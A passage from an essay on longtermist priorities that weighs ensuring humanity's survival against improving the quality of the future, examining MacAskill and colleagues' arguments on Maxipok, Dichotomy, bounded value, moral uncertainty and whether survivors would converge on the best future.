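The 1.9% figure holds if people's work removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, because 95% of the risk is in the badly-run one. An asteroid defence might instead remove one percentage point of risk from each. It would then be equally likely to save either world, and the expected quality of the saved future would still be 10%. The discount therefore applies mainly to work against war and reckless technology. That covers most of what longtermists worry about, since Ord and others think natural risks are very small.

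Whether it applies to AI is less clear. In the discussion below Forethought's announcement, one commenter pointed out that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world under a single authority might be safer but flourish less, so the worlds that need saving could be unusually good. MacAskill broadly agreed about the history but doubted that it is much of a guide to a world with advanced AI, and said he felt torn about centralised power.

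Another commenter's estimate of the risk depended on technical matters, such as how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, which seem to have little to do with how well people run the world. MacAskill replied that we should consider only the cases in which our work made the difference. If the technical problem were impossible, we would have failed, and if it were solvable, somebody else in a sensible world would already have solved it. That leaves worlds where the problem was solvable but nobody else had solved it, and he thinks those are probably in bad shape. This is a fair point, but it may prove less than he suggests, because a small field short of time could easily miss a solution even in a well-run world.

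MacAskill and Trammell offer a counterexample to their own argument. Nobody knows how capable an AI system could become with the best possible algorithms and a given amount of computing power. If it could become extremely capable, AI will probably reach dangerous levels sooner and the risk of takeover is higher. But a civilisation that survived could also create more value with the same computing power, so the worlds in most danger would be the ones most worth saving. If the risks in the earlier example are swapped, so that the world with an F of 19% has the 38% risk, the expected quality of a saved future is 18.1%, and work on survival is worth nearly twice what it seemed. MacAskill and Trammell think their original argument is stronger, because they aren't sure how strong the links in the counterexample are, but they admit this is debatable.

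### If another civilisation would take our place

The loss from human extinction is also smaller if somebody else would use the resources we leave behind. Another species on Earth might do so, and MacAskill and Trammell put the chance that one would build a civilisation after us above 50%. If the chance is 60% and the newcomers would do as well as we would, a 3% risk of a pandemic that kills only humans would take just 1.2 percentage points off S. This ignores the delay, and a wait of a hundred million years would use up a tenth of a billion-year future.

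They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. To see what follows, take the main example again and suppose that aliens would use half of the resources we would have used, and would use them as well as we should expect to ourselves. If both civilisations exist, they split that half evenly. Human extinction now destroys only half as much value, so ending all risk gains 1 point instead of 2. Perfecting quality gains less as well, because we would control only three quarters of the resources, but it still gains 54 points. The ratio goes up from 36 to 54. (MacAskill and Trammell's own formula gives 48, because it doesn't count the resources we would lose to the aliens.)

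Another commenter on the announcement cited an estimate that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left unused. That estimate relies on evidential decision theory, under which people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere. The commenter accepted that, under the more usual causal decision theory, we would create roughly no value if we went extinct.

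None of this makes AI takeover less bad compared with other failures, because a superintelligence with worthless goals would spread through space just as we might and would keep the aliens out. If it took the same share of resources as we would have, ending a 20% risk of takeover would gain 1.5 points in the alien example, compared with 54 for perfecting quality, and the ratio would again be 36. MacAskill and Trammell accept that takeover needs separate treatment. The replacement argument is therefore a reason to care somewhat less about pandemics and nuclear war, and to regard takeover as worse than an extinction that leaves space to aliens.

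### Who would do the work anyway

The ratio of 36 to 1 compares guaranteeing survival with making the future as good as it could feasibly be, and nobody can do either. The second is especially hard to achieve, since the best feasible future is by definition extremely unlikely. A donor needs to know what the next unit of money or effort will achieve toward each goal.

With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising F by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising S by one point. Suppose a billion dollars could raise either S by one point or F by 0.05 points. Raising S would add 0.1 points of expected value and raising F would add 0.04, so the money should go to survival, even though quality is the larger problem.

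How much additional work achieves depends partly on how much others are already doing, and MacAskill and Trammell think improving the quality of the future is much more neglected than ensuring survival. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save roughly 340,000 lives in expectation, worth about $3.4 trillion. MacAskill and Trammell say only that the value is more than $1 trillion. They don't expect anyone to spend this much, but they expect warning signs to turn some of the unexpressed demand for safety into money and political attention.

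Very few people have a comparable desire to see the resources of other star systems put to the best use. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that only around ten people work specifically on raising the odds of a near-best future.

The trillion-dollar figure does not show whether the public would pay trillions to avoid something that has never happened, because governments use the value of a statistical life to choose between ordinary safety projects. In the comments under the announcement, MacAskill argued that existential risk could be high only if many people failed badly at protecting their own lives. One reader replied that people fail in this way all the time when foresight is needed, since they spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone. Another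 noted that a careful AI company can't protect itself if a careless one goes ahead. If these readers are right, the demand for survival could go unexpressed until it is too late, and survival would remain neglected.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people face both the risk of their own death and the risk of human extinction. Having children can make up for some of the first risk but none of the second, so extinction risk always makes people more impatient. They consume more now and have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This result comes from a model, not from observing how people behave.

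News from 2026 supports MacAskill and Trammell. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median forecast from a panel of AI experts was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen. Still, people can favour a slowdown without being willing to make sacrifices for it.

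Some parts of Flourishing are not neglected. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that plenty of people already worry about authoritarian government, but they reply that we should compare the best opportunities in each area, and that very few people work on preventing military coups carried out with AI. This is a good reply, but people who work on survival can make the same argument, since there are surely neglected problems within AI safety and pandemic prevention.

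MacAskill and Trammell also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, and that this roughly cancels its greater neglectedness. If all their guesses were right, Flourishing's advantage in scale would remain, making it about 100 times more important. They conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as Surviving. Their caution seems wise, since each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten.

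The forum user jackva rejects the comparison for another reason, arguing that few projects predictably help with one and not the other. A project that raised S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 10.1% would add about 0.18 points, nearly twice as much as the extra survival alone. How much the ratio matters in practice therefore depends on how often people have to choose between the two.

### Current estimates of the risk

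When he announced the essays in 2025, MacAskill cited three estimates of the risk this century. The forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 4% chance of human extinction, and a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 1%. Ord's figure was 16% for existential catastrophe of every kind, based on the one-in-six estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice* (*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, 2023).

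More recent estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them.

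None of these estimates measures 1 − S. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far from extinction, so in that respect the panel's figures are too high. On the other hand, an AI takeover that left people alive in a worthless future would count as a failure to survive without adding to the death toll. The best we can do is check whether the answer changes with the estimate used. The table gives the ratio of the gain from perfecting quality to the gain from ending all risk.

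| Risk of a near-worthless future | Where the figure comes from | Ratio if F is 10% | Ratio if F is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Superforecasters, extinction | 891 | 99 |
| 4% | Metaculus, extinction | 216 | 24 |
| 10% | Expert panel, AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 81 | 9 |
| 15% | Expert panel, any catastrophe, rapid progress | 51 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 6 | Ord, existential catastrophe | 45 | 5 |
| 50% | A pessimist | 9 | 1 |
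| 90% | An extreme pessimist | 1 | 0.1 |

Quality is the larger problem on every published estimate in the table, even if F is as high as 50%. With F at 10%, the risk would have to exceed 90% before survival became the larger problem. MacAskill's own example has a risk of 20%, so the argument doesn't need the risk to be below 10%. One reader of the announcement thought it did, and protested that people who have studied AI risk closely can't defend a figure that low.

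But survival can deserve priority well before that point. A pessimist who puts the risk at 50% and F at 10% gets a ratio of 9. If progress on quality is just ten times harder, and the pessimist doubts that quality will stay more neglected, survival deserves slightly higher priority. The same reader argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they work on the problem. Others answered that the field attracts people who are already pessimistic, and that its members have strong social reasons to agree with one another.

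The choice of F matters as much as the choice of risk. Someone might think a civilisation that survived the arrival of superintelligent AI would use it to solve most of its other problems, and so put F at 90%. With a 15% risk, eliminating the risk would gain 13.5 points, while raising F to 100% would gain only 8.5. This person could agree with MacAskill about every danger this century and still conclude that survival is the larger problem.

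## How value is spread across possible futures

F is an average, so very different sets of futures can produce the same F. If F is 10%, every surviving civilisation might achieve a tenth of what is feasible, or one in ten might achieve nearly everything and the rest nearly nothing. By most definitions, civilisations that achieve nearly nothing have suffered an existential catastrophe, so making that outcome less likely reduces existential risk. But if every survivor achieves a tenth, there may be no further catastrophe to prevent, and a person who follows Maxipok has no reason to pursue the other nine tenths.

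The case for Maxipok therefore depends on the spread of value across possible futures as well as the average, as Bostrom accepted in his reply to Beckstead. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi work out what spread the rule would need and argue that likely futures probably don't have it.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi begin by comparing an action with a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline, and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if the person takes the action. If a future with a catastrophe counts as 0, the action raises expected value by

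(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

They call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second its trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is without a catastrophe. In MacAskill's main example, P is 80% and K is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If an action raised these to 82% and 10.5%, its existential impact would be 0.2 percentage points and its trajectory impact would be 0.41.

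*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this to restate Maxipok as a claim that could be false: in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. Suppose a foundation can fund either a project with an existential impact of 1 and no trajectory impact, or a project with an existential impact of 0.2 and a trajectory impact of 1.5. The second project has the greater overall impact but only a fifth of the first's existential impact, so the claim is false for this decision.

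Following Maxipok strictly could do harm even if the precise version were true, because two projects might reduce the risk equally while one also damages the future. The harmless project would do well on both measures, as the claim requires, but someone who looked only at the risk would have no reason to choose it.

### Why Dichotomy would support the rule

Dichotomy is the claim that, whatever we do, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one at or near zero and the other at some high value. To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi also assume that we can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the lower cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. On these assumptions, trajectory impact is always small, so an action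 with a large overall impact must get nearly all of it from reducing existential risk.

They call these assumptions fairly innocuous, but the clusters may have to be very narrow. Suppose every future in the upper cluster is worth between 99% and 100% of the best, and the chance of survival is 80%. Improving quality could gain at most 0.8 points, whereas ending all risk would gain about 20. But nobody can end all risk. If the best available project reduces it by a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain is about 0.01 points, far less than the maximum of 0.8 from improving quality. Dichotomy supports the rule only if the differences within the upper cluster are small compared with what a real project could do about risk, or if they are very hard to influence.

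A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned the other assumption, saying that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or continuing to develop it in the hope of making it safe would lower the risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on Maxipok, but people who want to improve the quality of the distant future don't know much more about what would work.

Dichotomy looks implausible at first, since a permanent dictator could presumably make the future wonderful, terrible or anything in between, but MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to defend it. One is that nearly all surviving civilisations might come to pursue what is best, which depends on how people will behave. The other two depend on the theory of value. Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach, or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that everything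 else is worth almost nothing by comparison.

### Common-sense utopia

Much of the appeal of the idea of a limit comes from how good an ordinary utopia sounds. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the natural world has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. It is natural to think that such a world would be close to the best possible, and that a civilisation that survived and grew rich would have a good chance of reaching it.

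Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the Better Futures essays. They measure the value of a future by asking which gamble would be exactly as good. If a guarantee of common-sense utopia is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, then it is worth 30%. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half of the best feasible one, and near-best if it is worth at least 90%. (Someone can think a gamble better in this sense and still think it wrong to take, because of the risk it would impose on other people.)

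In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi say that, intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If they are right, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1% of the best feasible future, but it might still be worth only 1%. People could call it mostly great only if they preferred it to an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people probably would prefer it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

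Their first argument against trusting the intuition is historical. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or ranks fixed at birth. Often it wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that these things were wrong. Many people think a moral catastrophe is also happening now, although they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. These views can't all be right about what matters most, but each implies that a society can lose much of its value through something most of its members accept.

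People in a common-sense utopia could make a similar mistake about questions that hardly arise today. They might own digital minds as people now own software, and treat them far worse than they should. Or they might give them full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. They might fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. This could be an excellent outcome if only conscious experience matters, but it could lose almost all the value the future could have had if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. They might also run each digital mind for a single task and then shut it down. These many brief, happy lives might add up to a great deal of value, but they might make the world worse if a life adds value only when its total well-being passes some threshold.

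It is hard to find a policy on these questions that every reasonable moral view would accept. Common-sense utopia might also be far too small. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

### Value as a product of factors

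MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future could then lose most of its value through one mistake. If it scored 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the scores would average 0.78, but their product would be only 0.02. They compare this with a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain.

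Now suppose that each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages 0.5, so the expected value of a future with N factors is

0.5 × 0.5 × … × 0.5 = 1 ÷ 2ᴺ.

With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 3%, of a perfect one. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 3.4%, and one at the 99.9th percentile, the best feasible future in this model, is worth 48%. The average future achieves about 6.5% of the value of that best feasible future, and only about 1.5% of futures achieve at least half of it.

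These numbers assume the factors are independent, which may be too pessimistic. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about happiness and freedom. If all five factors always took the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6 of its potential, or about 17%, rather than 3%. The future would still usually fall well short, but a single cause, such as better collective judgement, would improve every factor at once. The model also assumes that a zero on any one factor makes the whole future worthless. Someone who thinks a peaceful and happy world without much diversity is still very good could add the factors instead of multiplying them, and would then expect the future to be worth about half its potential.

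The product model does not support Dichotomy either way. If the factors are independent, most futures have a value near zero and the rest become gradually less common at higher values, with no second cluster at the top.

### Value with an upper limit

A person who still thinks that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as it gets can adopt a theory on which value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses theories that add up everyone's well-being and put the total through a function that keeps rising but never passes some maximum. As a simple example, let w be the well-being in the future, measured in common-sense utopias, and let the value of the future be

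w ÷ (1 + w).

One common-sense utopia is then worth half of the maximum, nine are worth 90%, and ninety-nine are worth 99%. A civilisation that filled one galaxy with utopias and one that filled a billion galaxies would both be so close to 100% that the difference would hardly matter. Humanity would in effect either die out early or achieve nearly all the value it could, as Dichotomy requires.

A limit on value also avoids the St Petersburg paradox. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value without a limit should pay any price to play. If value has a limit, the game is worth only a finite amount, and tiny chances of enormous prizes no longer outweigh everything else.

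But the limit has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If we replace the 1 in the formula with a billion, a common-sense utopia is worth only a billionth of the maximum, and surviving civilisations of different sizes can differ enormously in value. If we replace it with a billionth, even a world much worse than a common-sense utopia is close to the maximum. There would then be little to gain from the long future, so there would be no case for either putting existential risk first or improving quality.

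A defender also has to decide whose well-being to count. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the value of what we do today depends on how well people lived in ancient societies or aliens live in distant galaxies, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. They add that in a large universe the limit may make little practical difference. If aliens already have a thousand utopias' worth of well-being, then by the formula above, adding ten more utopias is 9.9 times as good as adding one, close to the ten times it would be without a limit. In an otherwise empty universe, it would be only 1.8 times as good.

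This holds for some functions but not for all. If the value of the universe is 1 − 2⁻ʷ, adding ten utopias is about twice as good as adding one, no matter how many exist elsewhere. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent as an example of a bounded function, and it has the same property once the total is large. A defender of bounded value can therefore avoid this objection by choosing the right function, but still faces the complaint that ancient societies and aliens shouldn't be relevant at all to how we compare futures.

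Alternatively, the limit could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But such a theory can, oddly, prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The theory must also combine good and bad things somehow, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find problems with both obvious methods.

One method applies the limit to goods and bads separately and then subtracts. Suppose humanity fills 10²² star systems with utopias but also creates one star system's worth of misery, as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. The goods come to almost 100% and the bads to 50%, so the future is worth 50%. An error affecting about one part in 10²² therefore removes half of all possible value. Under this method, a near-best future is almost impossible to reach, although the theory was meant to make it easy.

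The other method subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit. A future with a million galaxies of misery and an exactly balancing million galaxies of happiness is worth nothing. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises its value to half of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is strange, because such a small change should not turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Yet this is the only version they find that makes mostly great futures easy to reach.

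### No matching limit on badness

A lower limit on value is much less plausible than an upper one. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology would either end this civilisation painlessly or make it ten times as large. If ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper says below 10%, which appears to reverse the two outcomes.) This answer is at least plausible, because ten times as many people in torment does seem many times worse, even though ten times as many happy people may not seem ten times as good.

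If value has an upper limit but no lower one, futures can have any value below zero, and Dichotomy fails. This view also undermines the case for human survival that a defender of Maxipok wants to make. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who gave that worst future even a minuscule probability would have to conclude that survival is bad in expectation.

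### How much better the best could be

Dichotomy could also hold without any limit, if the best use of resources were vastly better than every other use. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, it would be the physical process that produces the most pleasure per joule. Turning a civilisation's resources into valorium would make its future enormously good, and any other use of them would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

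Their claim, Extremity of the Best, is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other positive uses people are likely to choose. The word "likely" matters because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that future people will choose worthless arrangements. They point out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. Some future people will presumably try to do good, which makes the best uses more common than they would be by chance.

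The evidence comes mostly from human experience. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Dostoevsky, who felt such happiness before his epileptic seizures that he thought a few seconds of it might be worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, the ratio is over sixty million to one. Bertrand Russell wrote in similar terms about love. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. In a survey that Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy reported in 2023, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It would take ten doublings in a row to reach a factor of a thousand. People may also be unable to judge such ratios from memory.

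Studies of perception offer some evidence on the other side. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings also follow this pattern, known as the Weber–Fechner law. If they do, even very large increases in whatever causes pleasure might produce only modest increases in pleasure.

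The two sets of evidence are compatible, because the law might hold within each kind of experience but not between kinds. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that holding one's newborn child could be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two ways of spending ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of their lives. In the second, they spend three days having the best experience any being could have, and the remaining time is no better than being unconscious. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years. Most people would probably choose the first option or be unsure, which suggests that they don't believe the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best human ones.

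However, this test is stricter than the claim requires. It compares the best possible experience with the peaks of human life, but Extremity of the Best compares it with the average of what future people are likely to create. If the best possible experience were a hundred times better than our peaks, and typical future experience were slightly less than a tenth as good as those peaks, the best would still be more than a thousand times better than the typical.

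We may also be unable to imagine how good experiences could be, because humans did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by being killed, but it can't gain anything comparable in that time, so natural selection favoured terrible pain more strongly than rapturous joy. Minds with a different history might have joys as great as our worst pains are bad. It is even harder to judge how good experiences could be on theories where more than pleasure matters, because nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

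MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim. They add that even if it is true, different groups might divide up the universe and only some might make valorium, so the total value could be anywhere between nearly nothing and nearly everything.

MacAskill's wider position depends on the best uses of resources being much better than typical ones, but not too much better. If typical uses were worth over half as much as the best, a civilisation that controlled most of the resources within reach would have a mostly great future without aiming for it, and work on Flourishing would achieve little. If they were worth less than a thousandth as much, most surviving civilisations that failed to make valorium would be near-worthless, and helping them to do better would itself count as reducing existential risk. The case against Maxipok is strongest between these two figures. They differ by a factor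 of five hundred, so the position isn't fragile, but the evidence doesn't rule out a ratio outside that range.

### Uncertainty about the theory of value

MacAskill and Assadi think uncertainty about these questions counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to a theory on which all futures fall into two tight clusters, near 0 and near 100, and 50% to one on which they spread evenly from 0 to 100. Averaging across the two theories gives a 40% chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90.

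*Beyond Existential Risk* acknowledges that this argument is incomplete, because the two theories may differ in how much value they place at stake. If the best future is worth 100,000 on the clustered theory and 100 on the other, every future on the other theory is worth at most 0.1% of the best future on the clustered theory, so the combined spread has two clusters again. To know whether uncertainty weakens Dichotomy, we need to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers do not agree on how to do this or on whether it makes sense.

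An example from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows how much depends on the method. Someone gives equal probability to three theories, each scaled so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The theories value four possible outcomes as follows.

| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
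| Limits above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If all three theories agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction, we can average each column, which gives a value of about 0.53 for common-sense utopia and about −3,334 for the worst feasible future.

A cautious plan might have a 90% chance of leading to common-sense utopia, with the rest split equally between the best feasible future and extinction. An ambitious plan might have a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The cautious plan would be worth about 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333, which is far worse than extinction.

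But we could scale the theories differently. On both the theory with no limit and the theory with a limit only above, suffering gets worse in proportion to its amount, so it seems natural to assume that the worst feasible future is equally bad under each. That requires multiplying every number in the first row by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 3,334 on average, the cautious plan about 167 and the ambitious plan about 1,667. Changing the scale, without changing anyone's view of the theories, takes the ambitious plan from much worse than extinction to ten times as good as the cautious plan.

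MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method of assigning the best feasible future the same value on every theory. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, anyone who learned of the discovery should have given theories that put no limit on value less than a billionth of their previous weight in choices of a familiar size, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods by which more is at stake if value has no limit. People who are unsure which theory is right should then act largely as though common-sense utopia falls far short of the best future.

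MacAskill and Assadi treat Extremity of the Best differently. They accept that, by some methods of comparison, the best futures are better if that claim is true, so people who think it unlikely should still act as though it were true. But they object that the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. Valorium might be ten times as good as other things, or a thousand times, or ten billion times. Unless the probabilities of these theories fall as fast as the multiples rise, the most extreme theory always contributes most to the total, and the expected value of the best use of resources has no finite limit. They conclude that such methods give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides.

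The objection is reasonable, but it also applies when Moorhouse and MacAskill let theories without a limit outweigh the rest. MacAskill, who co-wrote both works, can't easily use high stakes to show that a near-best future is hard to reach and then dismiss them when they would support Dichotomy. If we distrust these comparisons altogether, uncertainty is a reason not to be confident in Dichotomy, but it doesn't show that Dichotomy is false in expectation.

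### A weaker Dichotomy

Some critics think MacAskill and Assadi have chosen the wrong target. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, argues that Maxipok is a heuristic and therefore can't be true or false. He thinks we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use. He distinguishes it from "strong maxipok", the claim that almost everyone who aims impartially at good consequences should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim can be false, and he has argued against it.

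Cotton-Barratt isn't sure he would have accepted the precise version of Maxipok even when he broadly believed in the rule, and he doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the strong form of Dichotomy that goes with it. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance on finding better actions, not just an argument that they exist. This seems a fair account of what Bostrom meant by a rule of thumb. But Bostrom also told standard utilitarians that their first four priorities should all be reducing existential risk, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that some of Bostrom's writing supports the strong reading. MacAskill and Assadi are at least open about replacing the original rule with a more precise one.

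Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker Dichotomy that he finds much more plausible. He thinks that most of the things that could become locked in and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without any lock-in. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes by Ord's standard, so a person who followed Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't.

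The product model gives a rough idea of when he would be right. Suppose a lock-in fixes some of the factors at random levels, and that society would otherwise have got them completely right. The chance that the lock-in destroys over 90% of the future's value is 10% if it fixes one factor, about 33% if it fixes two, 60% if it fixes three and 80% if it fixes four. On this model, most lock-ins would be catastrophes only if they typically settled at least three major questions. A permanent world government might do that, but a treaty on asteroid ownership probably wouldn't. If society would otherwise have got the factors only partly right, a lock-in would destroy less value, so fewer lock-ins would be catastrophes.

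If Cotton-Barratt is right, Maxipok could be a good guide even though Dichotomy is false. Suppose there are ten equally likely lock-ins, nine of which would destroy 95% of the future's value and one of which would destroy half. The milder one would account for only about 6% of the expected loss, so ignoring it would make little difference unless it was much easier to prevent than the others.

However, someone who thinks only about preventing catastrophes may also ignore the differences between them. A lock-in that leaves 8% of the future's value and one that leaves 2% are both catastrophes by Ord's standard, so Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If some lock-in were almost certain, increasing the value it leaves from 2% to 8% would be worth about as much as raising the chance of escaping it by six percentage points.

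## Whether a surviving civilisation would seek the best future

The most natural defence of putting survival first is that our descendants will have time to learn what a near-best future looks like. Nobody knows this now, but they may have millions of years to find out, and may then build it. Even if very few possible futures are near-best, they might still reach one because they would be trying to.

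In an email reproduced in Beckstead (2013), *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would over time "asymptote to the optimal track". In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. They take Bostrom to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. If so, few civilisations would end up in between, and Dichotomy would hold.

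For a surviving civilisation to bring about the best future, its people have to find out what is good, care enough to act on it, have the power to do so, and not be blocked by earlier decisions. If each step has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 24%. Even at 90% each, it is only 66%.

### Finding out what is good

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that some encouraging signs are not strong evidence of future agreement. The signs are that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, that many of their disputes are really about facts, and that attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have moved in the same direction across much of the world.

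People with different moral views can agree today partly because some things, such as health, are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. But if they could redesign minds, the first might choose uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might think nearly worthless. So such agreement may not last as people gain more power to change the world. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

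We judge the past by values we inherited from it, so history would probably look like moral progress to us however it had gone. If liberal values spread because they suit industrial economies, they may not last in an economy that no longer needs human labour. Many oppressed groups also won their rights by protesting, but chickens, people who don't yet exist and digital minds designed never to complain can't protest.

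Superintelligent advisers might settle ethical questions that humans can't, by finding arguments that would never occur to a person. Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, meaning that humans are barely able to do philosophy at all. Forethought accepts that AI will probably come to reason about ethics better than any person. But people may choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

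The chance of agreement also depends on whether there is a moral truth to find. Moral realists think there are facts about value that don't depend on what anybody believes. If they are right, careful thinkers have something to converge on. On a common alternative view, each person should aim at the outcome they would prefer after ideal reflection. People start with different intuitions and would reflect in different ways, so there is little reason to expect them all to prefer the same outcome. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

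This argument is only as strong as the claim that near-best futures are a narrow target. If a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future can get, people need to agree on much less, and they may already agree on most of it.

### An immortal dictator

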